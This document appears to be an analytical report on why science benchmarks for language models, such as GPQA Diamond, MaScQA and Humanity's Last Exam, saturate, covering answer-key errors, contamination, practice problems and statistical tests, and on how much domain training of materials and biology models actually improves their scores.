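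A paired test takes this into account. For two models, it randomly swaps their scores on each problem and recomputes the gap, repeating this many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. GPT-6 Astra leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 6.1 points. Under the index's formula, even with the full n, that is 1.6 standard errors, short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. In Chen and colleagues' paired test, chance produced such a gap less than 1% of the time. The same test could not separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6 Sol, which is 2.3 points behind. FrontierMat therefore still separates some of the leading models, so it is not "highly saturated."

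Even comparing answers question by question doesn't reliably separate the leader on GPQA Diamond from the fifth-placed model. At best for the leader, the two models disagreed on only three questions and the leader was right on all three. But if they were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same model one time in four.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports from large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and up-to-date scores. They then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English, which brought the total to 60. Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

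Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, meaning they could no longer clearly separate the top models. The share was 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age is not statistically significant. Some of the newer benchmarks may have been saturated when they were released. The best models already scored close to 90% on MatQnA, the set of questions about materials images and spectra, when it came out.

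The 29 include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench as well as saturated ones, because the index measures only how close the top models are. The total would be lower with the full n. The sample also favours benchmarks that developers like to report, excludes questions with images, and has no benchmark specific to materials science among its 60. The counts suggest only that, on about half of the popular text benchmarks, the gap between the best and fifth-best models is too small to mean much.

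### The score histories of MaScQA and GPQA

MaScQA went from moderately hard to nearly saturated in about three years. GPT-4 scored 62% in 2023, Bajan and Lambard later found about 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues got 94.8% from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in 2026. Out of 650 questions, the number of wrong answers fell from about 247 to 104 to 34.

The three tests used different prompts and marking, and Chen and colleagues ran Qwen in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. These differences must explain some of the 33-point rise, but the rise is too large for them to explain most of it.

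Chen and colleagues tested only two models on MaScQA, too few to calculate the index, which uses the top five. One of them, a Qwen model, scored 8.3 points below the weakest of the five general-purpose models on FrontierMat. Those five would presumably score at least as high as Qwen on MaScQA, and with only five points left to gain, their scores could hardly differ much.

Scores on GPQA rose faster. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in November 2023, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Random guessing would score 25%. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard is currently 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra.

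Those figures come from three separate sources, but Vals AI's leaderboard provides a history measured by one tester. On it, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.25%, Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 91.67%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 95.45%. The rise took less than two years, and no model that Vals AI tested in the next six months or so, up to the start of September, scored higher.

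A model's GPQA Diamond score can depend on prompts and settings. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most developers' own scores agreed closely with its standardised runs, but there are exceptions. GLM 4.6 has 82.9% in the data that Akhtar and colleagues used and 74.5% on Vals AI's leaderboard. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% with its reasoning mode on and 79.6% with it off. These differences are small compared with the rise in scores from 39% to 96% over the benchmark's history, but they are larger than the 5.3-point spread among the current top 26 models on Vals AI's leaderboard.

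### Why the ceiling can be below 100%

If 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 96%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, so it disagreed with the key on about seven questions. We can't tell from the score how many of those disagreements may be errors in the key rather than the model's mistakes.

There are reasons to trust this answer key more than most. Expert validators' answers agreed with it on every Diamond question, and Akhtar and colleagues list no known problems with the subset. But expert review sometimes misses errors. Vals AI follows the original GPQA paper's prompts as closely as it can, and one version of its prompt begins with five worked examples from experts. In one of them, a chemist dissolves 0.056 grams of iron in 10 millilitres of hydrobromic acid at 0.1 moles per litre, then adds potassium permanganate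 at 0.02 moles per litre. The task is to find the volumes at which the permanganate will have used up each substance it reacts with.

The iron amounts to 0.001 moles. According to the example's own explanation, one unit of permanganate reacts with five of iron, so the iron needs 0.0002 moles of permanganate, which is 10 millilitres, but the explanation gives 25. The bromide from the acid takes another 10 millilitres, as in the explanation, so the two points are at 10 and 20. The key has 25 and 35, and none of the four options has 10 and 20. The question also doesn't include enough acid to dissolve all of the iron.

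This example is part of the prompt, so it doesn't lower any model's score, and the filter for the Diamond subset might well have removed it. But it shows how a model can get the mark on a faulty item. Only two of the options have two points, and only one of those has them 10 millilitres apart. A model that does the chemistry correctly can find that its answer is missing, work out which option the question writer must have meant, and choose it. Wrong keys in multiple-choice tests therefore lower the ceiling by less than one would expect, and some of the highest scores may partly reflect skill at guessing what the question writer intended. A model trained on the key can score above the ceiling.

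Ambiguity lowers the ceiling as well. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for any task:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

Here H(Y) is how uncertain the answer is before anyone reads the question, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the question removes. Suppose a question has four equally likely options, which is two bits of uncertainty. If the wording rules out two options but doesn't settle which of the other two the author meant, it has removed one bit, and R* is 0.5. No model, however large, can do better than pick one of the two and be right half the time. (The two numbers agree only in this example, because R* measures information and not accuracy.)

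Majumdar splits the shortfall into a part that more information would remove and a part that would remain because the answer is a matter of taste. In science questions, the shortfall should come mostly from missing information. For example, the OmniMatBench question that asks for a stiffness doesn't name a unit, and adding "in GPa" would fix it.

To look for such ceilings in real benchmarks, Majumdar applied Akhtar and colleagues' index to four types of task. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had high saturation with top scores well below the maximum, and so did two question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC. A ceiling set by ambiguity would produce this pattern, but so would a weakness shared by all current models. The index uses only the scores, so it can't tell whether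 a benchmark is saturated or the models have stagnated.

Checking a benchmark's items can show whether an apparent limit of the models is partly a fault in the benchmark. For example, Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The check takes little work for a nearly saturated exam benchmark, because few questions are left. Qwen missed about 34 on MaScQA, and GPT-6 Astra missed about seven on GPQA Diamond. Specialists could work through those questions without seeing the key. If they mostly agreed with the models, the benchmark would have nothing more to measure, but if they mostly agreed with the key, the last few points would still be meaningful. They would also need to check a sample of the questions the models were marked right on, because an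 answer that matches an error in the key is scored as correct.

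## Why do exam-style questions saturate so quickly?

Between 2023 and 2026, the best published score on MaScQA, a materials science benchmark, rose from 62% to nearly 95%. Several factors may explain such fast saturation. The answers are common in training text, and developers can mass-produce similar problems for practice. The questions may also leak into training data, the answer options may give clues, and a short test can't separate models that are nearly equal. Practice on similar problems probably explains most of the speed. Leaks get more attention, but their effect is hard to measure.

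### Established knowledge

Exams cover material that teachers agree on, which has been written down many times. The steel question described earlier uses a method for calculating how much of each solid forms on cooling, and practically every introductory metallurgy textbook explains it. Training on a large share of the web probably exposes a model to hundreds of versions of that method.

HLE-Diamond, which tests rare facts, provides some evidence for this explanation. It is a refined, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which was designed to be too hard for the models of 2024. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but only 58% and 50%, respectively, on the knowledge half. HLE's questions are meant to be hard to answer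 with a quick web search, so models seem to lose points where a fact is obscure. The two halves may differ in other ways, though, including how many errors their answer keys contain.

The availability of textbook knowledge doesn't explain when exam-style questions saturated. The textbooks already existed when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and GPT-4 answered 93% of MaScQA's matching questions correctly, which mostly test recall. By the accuracies that Zaki and colleagues reported for each question type, about 173 of GPT-4's roughly 243 errors were on numerical questions. In 2026 the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made only about 34 errors in total. Even if all of those were numerical, at least about two thirds of the improvement came from calculations. GPT-4 had presumably seen the relevant formulas in training, but later models were much better at using them.

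### Practice problems

Exam-style questions are self-contained and a program can check the answers, so developers can produce practice problems in bulk with little human work per problem. Zhu and colleagues describe how they did this for MatVerse, their materials science model.

For problems with trusted answers, they used the distillation method described earlier, which keeps only the teacher model's correct solutions. When an attempt failed, the teacher tried again, up to a limit. The teachers included Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max. For some problems that had an answer but no worked solution, they gave the teacher the answer and told it to write a solution leading there without mentioning that it had been given the answer.

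A model then wrote variants of existing problems, keeping the topic, reasoning and answer structure but changing the numbers, materials or conditions. For example, changing the grain size in the earlier Hall-Petch question from 10 to 25 micrometres changes the answer from 59.8 to 47 MPa. Nobody has to work out the new answer by hand. The teacher attempted each variant ten times, and 2,240 of the 5,938 variants passed the six-in-ten agreement rule.

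Zhu and colleagues found that the teacher's repeated answers agreed most often on well-defined calculations and least often on problems that need long reasoning or allow a range of answers. The filter therefore favours problems that look like exam questions. A problem from current research would do badly at both stages, because there is no trusted answer to compare with and ten attempts to interpret ambiguous data would probably give different answers.

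The practice questions were also similar to the tests. The prompt for writing variants describes its examples as coming from "the same benchmark distribution" but doesn't name the benchmark. For quantitative problems, the model had to give a single final answer without its unit, as required by MatSciBench, one of the three benchmarks on which Zhu and colleagues tested MatVerse. Another is MaCBench, a set of 1,153 questions about images from chemistry and materials research. Zhu and colleagues used the MaCBench images as search queries to find related images in a large collection. A teacher model then wrote about 119,000 questions on the related images, using MaCBench's task types and answer formats. Zhu and colleagues didn't reuse MaCBench's questions, and they checked for similar wording, but they marked the flagged questions instead of removing them.

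Training a model on exam-style problems is like students working through past papers, and there is nothing improper about it. A small pilot model's score on OmniMatBench's calculations rose from 8% to 21% after this kind of training. But a higher score after such training can reflect better materials science, familiarity with the format, or both. Large developers presumably train their models on far more problems than Zhu and colleagues did, but they publish little about it. The argument that this training drives saturation therefore rests on small cases like this one and on the timing of the rise in calculation scores.

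### Leaked questions

Contamination means that a model's training data include a benchmark's items or close copies of them. MaScQA is an obvious candidate for contamination because the exam papers and official answer keys are public. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and others (2024) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. They also note that Schaeffer (2023) got nearly perfect accuracy by training a model directly on the test questions, which shows that models can memorise a test.

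It is harder to find out whether a particular score owes anything to leaks. There are three common methods.

A completion test shows the model part of a benchmark question and asks for the rest. A model that has never seen the question might guess the right answer, but it shouldn't be able to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong option. Deng and others (2024, also cited by Akhtar and colleagues) found that GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with suspiciously high accuracy. This is good evidence that the models had seen the questions, though it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. A model can fail the test and still have learned the answers.

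Rewording benchmark questions tests whether a model has memorized their exact text. If a model has memorized a question about copper and silver, replacing them with invented metals, as Yoshitake and colleagues did for MaterialFigBENCH, should lower its score. But this method works poorly for models trained on material like MatVerse's, which is largely reworded problems. Such a model would handle the swap well, and the tester might conclude that it had never seen anything like the original.

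The third method is to use an exam that took place after the model's training ended. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected thirteen public competitions in physics, chemistry and biology, including the 2025 and 2026 international physics and chemistry olympiads. Olympiad medallists checked the items, and the researchers tested fourteen recent models. The best models earned the equivalent of medals on several of the international exams, but they were weaker in chemistry and at staying consistent over long problems.

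Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the medals on the 2026 exams, because the paper came out in August of that year. They could explain the results on older exams, such as the 2023 biology olympiad. A stronger test would compare one model's scores on exams from before and after its training data end, since a sudden drop at that date would point to leaks. Good results on very recent exams suggest that models would have scored well on exam-style questions without leaks. New olympiad problems resemble old ones, so practice on the old ones probably explains much of the success.

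### Answer options and small tests

Multiple-choice questions reward lucky guesses and let a model eliminate options that are implausible or don't fit the wording. Akhtar and colleagues cite Chandak and others (2025), who found that on some multiple-choice benchmarks a model can learn to pick the right option without reading the question. This can happen when the question writers leave a pattern, such as making the correct option longer than the others.

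Answer options can't be a necessary cause, however, because tests without them, such as MATH-500, also saturate. On MaScQA's numerical questions without options, GPT-4 scored 39%. Qwen made about 34 errors on MaScQA, so it must have scored at least 85% on these questions even if all its errors were there. Rewriting GPQA Diamond's questions as free-response questions and retesting the models could show how much the options still help. With only 198 questions, this would be a small experiment.

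The small number of questions makes high scores impossible to tell apart, though it doesn't raise them. By the standard-error formula with the full number of questions, it would take about 1,700 questions to show that the 1.5-point gap between the first and fifth models on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard is real. A paired test would need fewer, but probably still more than the benchmark's 198. Adding questions would therefore help only partly. It would show which of two excellent models is slightly better at graduate-level questions, but that may not be what anyone wants to know.

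### Six hypotheses and 60 benchmarks

These explanations predict which benchmarks should saturate first. Akhtar and colleagues tested six such predictions on the 60 benchmarks for which they had computed their saturation index.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference, but only 4 of the 60 are private |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | True of the raw figures, but the English-only tests are 16 months older on average |
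| Tests written by people last longer than machine-written ones | Expert-written tests are less saturated than others of similar age; machine-written ones are also unsaturated, but new |
| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than open answers | No meaningful difference (28 benchmarks against 31) |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | Age matters somewhat; citations don't once age is taken into account |
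| Tests that fill in a fixed template saturate faster | No reliable difference (14 benchmarks against 46) |

Akhtar and colleagues then put all the properties into one regression. The most consistent effects were that older tests were more saturated and tests with more questions were less so. Private test sets, answer format and varied templates had no reliable effect. They conclude that a private test set isn't enough to keep a benchmark useful.

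That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Suppose 50% of public tests saturated but only 25% of private ones. In a sample of four private tests, two or more would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so a large benefit could easily go unnoticed. Artificial Analysis has nonetheless favored private tests, and those with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of its index of general ability. Privacy protects against leaks but not against practice on similar problems, so if practice is the main cause of saturation, secrecy should help only a little, and not for long.

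The effect of test size is partly built into the index, whose error term shrinks as the number of questions grows. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%, the index is 0.94 for a test with 200 questions and 0.53 for one with 20,000. The smaller test counts as very highly saturated and the larger as moderately saturated, although the models' scores are the same. Some link between size and saturation was therefore bound to appear, and it doesn't show that larger tests take longer to saturate as models improve.

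Age is harder to interpret. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores bunch together because developers repeatedly optimise against the same fixed target. But older tests may also be easier, because they were written to challenge weaker models. The data are a snapshot of benchmarks that differ in many ways at once, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the cause. To identify it, one could publish half of a new benchmark's questions, keep the other half private from the start, and check whether scores on the two halves diverge.

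### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It was an attempt to delay saturation after models had come close to top scores on earlier general tests. According to Epoch AI, it has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers kept only questions that leading models failed.

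Such a filter guaranteed low scores at launch. Scale AI reported that models in early 2025 answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. About a year later, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the questions without images. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Part of that last rise must come from the cleaner set of questions, but a good part probably reflects better models.

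So the filter worked for a while. Two years after GPQA Diamond's release, the best models were within a few points of the maximum score, while HLE-Diamond still separates the best models after almost as long. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because it was saturated, and a few weeks later it replaced the original HLE with HLE-Diamond.

The filter also raised the share of faulty questions, because models fail a question when it is too hard for them or when its answer key is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain too, since a correct answer doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Human review can remove some of them, but the reviewers have to catch errors in questions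 chosen for being very hard.

Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, checked all 2,500 items. Outside specialists reviewed each one, several models attempted it, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 items unchanged, corrected and approved 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because they couldn't establish whether the question or key was right. The first round was deliberately strict, and some corrections affected only the worked solution, which isn't scored, so the three quarters of items that didn't pass unchanged don't all have wrong keys.

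The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions needed correcting. The corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 7.8 points on the whole text-only set, and by 29.9 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the set (7.8/29.9). The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. So roughly a quarter of the text questions needed a change to the wording or answer, though some of the changes only fixed notation.

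Many biology and chemistry questions had these faults. Among the questions that failed the first check, 38.2% of those in biology and medicine had a wrong answer in the key, and about a third of those in chemistry had a key that was wrong or impossible to verify. The rates for all biology and chemistry questions are lower. One chemistry question described three copies of a protein, each with a lipid attached, but its molecular masses were wrong, so no lipid could account for the total. With corrected masses, the lipid is cardiolipin.

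The corrections warrant some caution. Models helped find the faults and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new answer keys towards the answers that models give, and several of Zhai's co-authors work on Alibaba's Qwen models. But specialists made the final decisions, and the scores fit the simple explanation. Once corrected, the faulty questions were about as easy as the rest, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 48.9% on them and 48.2% on the full set.

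HLE's difficulties suggest a trade-off between making questions hard and keeping their answer keys reliable. Established knowledge makes answer keys reliable, but it is also the easiest for models to learn. Experts can make questions harder by moving towards the edge of what is known, but then they disagree more often about the answers, as the 689 uncertain items show. Scale AI, one of the organisers, says it replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool.

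### Mastery or exposure?

Akhtar and colleagues point out that near-perfect scores on a valid test may simply reflect mastery, so a saturated exam has not necessarily failed. On this view, current models get nearly full marks on MaScQA because they know undergraduate materials science and can do the calculations. This is probably at least partly right, given how well models do on recent olympiads.

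One inexpensive way to check would be to test the same model on MaScQA and on GATE papers written after its training data ends. The syllabus and style would be the same, but the questions would be new. If the model scored about 95% on both, it would have mastered the exam's content by any reasonable standard. If it scored only 80% on the new papers, the likely reason would be leaks of the old ones or heavy practice on them, unless the new papers were harder. Thousands of people take the exam, so their average marks would show whether the difficulty had changed.

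Consistency is another sign of mastery. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 simple prompts in groups of four closely related ones. They cover everyday tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single prompts right. When they had to get all four prompts in a group right, their average was 85.8%, and the range widened to between 80.5% and 92.4%.

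This sounds worse than it is, because a model that gets 97% of prompts right, with random errors, would get all four right about 89% of the time. The strict score mostly counts the same occasional errors more harshly. Still, it separates models that looked almost identical, and the idea would carry over to exam questions. For example, a model that solves the Hall-Petch problem for 10-micrometre grains but fails for 25-micrometre grains hasn't mastered it.

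Solutions contain information that the score doesn't capture. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a language model judge could tell stronger models from weaker ones by comparing their solutions to questions both had answered correctly, including questions from GPQA Diamond. The paper then used the judge's verdicts to predict how well each model would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one.

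For science questions, most of this information was in the reasoning that models write before they answer, and hiding that reasoning more than tripled the error. The method isn't dependable yet. In science, it did no better than the simple assumption for models from late 2024, and judges from that period underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out a few months later. It also needs the full reasoning, which developers of closed models often don't release, so only they could apply it to many of the strongest models.

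## What do benchmarks show about the value of training a model on science?

Training a language model on science usually raises its scores on science benchmarks. In studies that compare a materials science model with the model it was trained from, the gains range from about two points to nearly twenty. It is harder to tell how much of a gain reflects better scientific ability, because a group adapting a model to its own field can easily train it on problems like those in the tests.

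### What a fair comparison needs

If a science-trained model beats a general-purpose one, the training may have helped, or its makers may simply have started from a better model. To find out, testers should compare the same model before and after the training, under these conditions:

- Both versions get the same prompts and settings, since settings alone can move a score by several points.
- Each version answers every question several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run.
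- Both versions also take tests from outside the field, since further training can wear away other skills.
- The training data leave out the papers and textbooks behind the test questions.

It also helps to have a control model that gets all the same training except the science data. Without one, a gain could come from practice with the answer format, for example. The main published comparisons in materials science and biology each fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

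### Early models on MSQA

HoneyBee, a materials model from 2023, was trained on materials questions and answers that its makers generated and refined in stages. *MSQA* tested HoneyBee alongside two chemistry models, Mol-Instructions and LlaSMol, and several general-purpose models. On the long-answer questions, HoneyBee scored 19.5%, LlaSMol 4.8% and Mol-Instructions 0.2%. Three small general-purpose models scored between 46% and 61%, and xAI's Grok-3 scored about 85%.

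MSQA's builders attribute the low scores of the science-trained models to overfitting, or fitting too closely to the training examples, and to the mismatch between those examples and MSQA's questions. LlaSMol, for example, often wrapped chemical names in the special tags it had learned in training. The true/false results support this explanation. HoneyBee scored 8.8%, and ignorance of materials science is unlikely to explain a score so far below the 50% or so expected from guessing. HoneyBee probably failed to answer most questions with "yes" or "no", the words the scoring program looked for. When given relevant paragraphs from papers, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 51% to 87% on the long answers, while HoneyBee fell to 2.7%.

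These results show that the early specialist models answered questions poorly, but they don't show that science training made them worse. HoneyBee is older than all the general-purpose models in the comparison, so none of them can be the model it started from.

### MatVerse against its starting point

Zhu and colleagues did test their materials model, MatVerse, against the model they built it from, Intern-S2-Preview. It gained on three measures and lost slightly on the fourth:

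| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatSciBench | 58.45 | 63.59 | +5.14 |
| MaCBench | 65.05 | 67.22 | +2.17 |
| OmniMatBench, calculations | 21.98 | 24.45 | +2.47 |
| OmniMatBench, free-form questions | 28.67 | 27.59 | −1.08 |

Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. By the standard-error formula, the MatSciBench gain is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real. The MaCBench gain is about 25 questions out of 1,153, or 1.1 standard errors, which is too small to rule out luck from the totals alone. A paired test might be able to rule it out.

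The MaCBench gain is also the hardest to interpret, because Zhu and colleagues used MaCBench's own images to find about 80% of their training examples. Two points is a small gain given that much help. The average also combines large rises and falls. Scores rose by about 20 points on hand-drawn molecules and on recognising laboratory equipment, but fell from 59.8% to 55.3% on questions that require reasoning. They fell from 90% to 40% on spectra, though such round figures suggest that there were very few spectra questions.

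On MatSciBench, the improvement came from numerical problems, where accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.6%. Accuracy stayed at about 9% on problems that ask for a formula and about 50% on problems with images. This pattern matches the training data, whose text portion was largely worked solutions to problems like these.

Two comparisons suggest that fine-tuning of this kind helps less when the starting model is already good. The small pilot model gained nearly 13 points on OmniMatBench's calculations, while the full-sized one, which had already had much scientific training, gained 2.5. A version of Intern-S2 about eleven times larger scored 70.9% on MatSciBench, well ahead of MatVerse. MatVerse costs much less to run, which may be reason enough to build it. But all of its tests concern materials and chemistry, so they can't show whether it lost ability elsewhere.

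### The FrontierMat adaptation study

Chen and colleagues report a far larger gain. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the open-weight model that scored 94.8% on MaScQA, continued its pretraining on the 10.9 billion tokens described earlier, and fine-tuned it on the 133,000 examples also described there. The materials text came from about 2.1 million papers, 1.8 million of them on composites and the rest on two-dimensional materials such as graphene. They also added two components meant to help the model connect evidence across scales.

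The first changed how often the model trained on each kind of paper. Chen and colleagues sorted the materials text into 99 groups by material family, scale and source. A stronger model then tried 786 problems with a block of text from one group as reference material. A block counted as useful if it made the model favour the right answer more strongly than a copy of the same block with its words shuffled. Both versions have the same vocabulary, so the comparison isolates the effect of the text's meaning. Chen and colleagues then weighted each group's natural share of the training by e^(3z), where z is how many standard deviations the group's usefulness lies above the average. A group one standard deviation above average therefore appeared about 20 times as often, relative to its natural share, as an average group.

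The second component is a version of the self-distillation described earlier. Chen and colleagues worried that if the model learned from evidence at all scales at once, one scale might dominate the others, so they attached three small modules to the model, one each for the micro, meso and macro scales. The micro module, for example, learned from a frozen copy of the model that was given the problem along with evidence about defects and other atomic-scale structure. A fourth module learned to combine the three.

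The baseline for the adapted model was Alibaba's official release of Qwen, and both models were tested with the same prompts and settings. The FrontierMat scores are averages over 16 answers per problem.

| Test | Official Qwen (%) | Adapted model (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMat | 36.7 | 55.4 | +18.7 |
| MatSciBench, text questions | 58.4 | 72.4 | +14.0 |
| MSQA, true/false questions | 65.2 | 73.8 | +8.6 |
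| MaScQA | 94.8 | 94.9 | +0.1 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 79.0 | 79.8 | +0.8 |

Anyone who tested the two models only on MaScQA would have concluded that the training achieved nothing, because Qwen had almost no room left to improve there. MatSciBench also consists of textbook problems, yet scores on it rose by 14 points. The gain was therefore hidden on MaScQA by saturation rather than by the exam format itself.

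General ability seems to have held up. The largest loss was 2.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. But the general scores look low. Official Qwen got 84.6% on GSM8K's school word problems, about ten points below its score on MaScQA. The general tests' scoring probably missed some correct answers, and if so, a small decline could go unnoticed.

### How much of the gain is materials science?

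The answer format may explain part of the adapted model's 18.7-point lead over official Qwen on FrontierMat. The benchmark has 98 problems with one correct option and 232 with several. Nearly 16 of the 18.7 points come from the 232, on which official Qwen scored 16.1% and the adapted model 38.3%. These problems have 2.33 correct options on average, and the printed examples offer four or six options. FrontierMat gives half a point for an incomplete answer and nothing for an answer that includes a wrong option, so picking one option at random would score somewhere between 19% and 29%, more than official Qwen did.

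So Qwen was presumably losing many points by selecting too many options, and part of the gain may come from selecting fewer wrong ones. The adapted model picked all the correct options plus a wrong one on only 5% of these problems, while four of the five general-purpose models in the comparison did so on 35% to 49%. The fine-tuning would have encouraged the model to be more selective, since it included questions with a true-or-false verdict on every option and 3,400 items that Chen and colleagues describe as "format-aligned".

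Restraint can't explain the whole gap. Judging from the published figures, scores on the single-answer problems rose from about 85% to 96%, and the half-point rule doesn't apply to those problems. MatSciBench has no answer options. Still, the printed prompts don't mention the scoring rule, and it would be easy to tell official Qwen about it and see how much of the gap closes.

A second problem is the lack of a control. Most of the fine-tuning examples were general, including many in mathematics, code and science reasoning. Chen and colleagues compare their model with the official release, not with a copy that had the same general training but no materials data, so the study can't show how much the 2.1 million papers contributed.

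Their smaller experiments don't settle it either. They trained several versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and the training data for every version included materials papers. Each of the last three rows of the table shows a version that differs in one way from the version in the first row. The 513 new problems came from papers outside the training data and were produced by the same method as the materials questions for fine-tuning.

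| Version of the small model | 513 new problems (%) | FrontierMat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and fine-tuning | 35.9 | 18.0 |
| With weighted papers | 39.4 | 18.3 |
| With distillation, one module | 59.0 | 20.1 |
| With distillation, modules for each scale | 59.4 | 20.5 |

Distillation made by far the largest difference, but splitting it by scale added only 0.4 points on either test, well within the margin of error. The weighting added 3.5 points on the new problems but only 0.3 on FrontierMat, which is indistinguishable from no gain. The small model couldn't make much use of long evidence, so its teacher was a 35-billion-parameter model rather than a copy of itself. It is not surprising that a tiny model improves by learning from one more than forty times its size.

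The FrontierMat column is even weaker evidence than it appears. Picking one random option on every problem would score between about 19% and 28% overall, depending on the number of options. All four versions score at or below the level of guessing, where a good training method and a useless one could easily look the same.

### Did the model read the answers?

Chen and colleagues state that no FrontierMat problem, option or answer entered the training. But a model could also learn the withheld outcomes from training on the studies that reported them. An appendix lists what they removed from the corpus: retracted papers, clinical medicine papers, papers in languages other than English and Chinese, everything from 2026 onwards, and a random 1% of the rest. The list doesn't mention the papers behind FrontierMat's problems, although Chen and colleagues do say they removed the papers behind the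 513 new problems.

The overlap between the benchmark and the training papers could be considerable. Chen and colleagues screened 25,182 articles from 2022 to 2026 for studies to use in the benchmark. Composites dominate both the benchmark and the training papers. Some of the training text was short summaries and data extracted from papers, which would repeat a study's main result.

The training budget was enough to train the model on the average paper slightly less than once, and a single pass probably wouldn't make it memorize a particular strength value. But the model might well learn a general result, such as which braiding pattern was strongest, and that can be enough to answer a multiple-choice question. The general-purpose models may have been trained on the same papers, so their FrontierMat scores are open to similar doubt.

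Chen and colleagues could use data they already have to test whether leaks explain the adapted model's gain. They recorded the publication year of most sources, and some of the results are unpublished. If the model gained as much on the unpublished and 2026 studies as on the older ones, leaks would not be the explanation. Few problems come from unpublished or 2026 studies, so the answer would be rough, but a gain that disappeared on them would be easy to see.

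The same group built FrontierMat and the model, and designed the two new components after seeing where models did badly on the benchmark. It set the weighting using 786 problems with the same mix of topics as FrontierMat. FrontierMat was therefore partly a development tool, and scores on a development tool tend to overstate a model's ability. The gains on MSQA and MatSciBench are more persuasive in this respect because other groups built those tests, although MSQA's source papers could also be in the corpus.

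There is therefore good evidence that training improved Qwen at materials questions, but weaker evidence that the adapted model matches GPT-6 Astra. It scored 72.4% on MatSciBench, below the 75% that two older general-purpose models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, reached in the benchmark's original paper. The settings differed, but a model as good as GPT-6 Astra at materials science should easily outscore both.

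### GPT-Rosalind and LifeSciBench

In biology, a specialised model from OpenAI can be compared with the general-purpose model it was built from. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented a model for biology, drug discovery and turning laboratory results into treatments in April, and an updated version followed in June. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI made the updated version by further training its general-purpose model GPT-5.5.

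Two weeks later OpenAI published a benchmark to go with it, *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues). Its 750 tasks were written by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years' experience in biotechnology or pharmaceuticals. The tasks read like requests to a knowledgeable colleague, and about half come with files such as gene sequences, tables or images. Models may browse the web. Each task has its own rubric, with 25 scoring points on average, and a reply passes if it earns at least 70% of the marks.

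OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives these pass rates:

| Tasks | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-Rosalind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 25.7 | 36.1 |
| Linking laboratory evidence to patients | 36.8 | 57.7 |
| Text only | 29.9 | 45.1 |
| With files or web links | 21.9 | 28.1 |

A gap of 10.4 points on 750 tasks is much too large to be due to chance. The gain was more than twice as large on text-only tasks as on those with files, and OpenAI reports little improvement on designing genetic constructs, where the output has to be exact enough to use. The benchmark is far from saturated, since there were 171 tasks that none of the five models tested passed.

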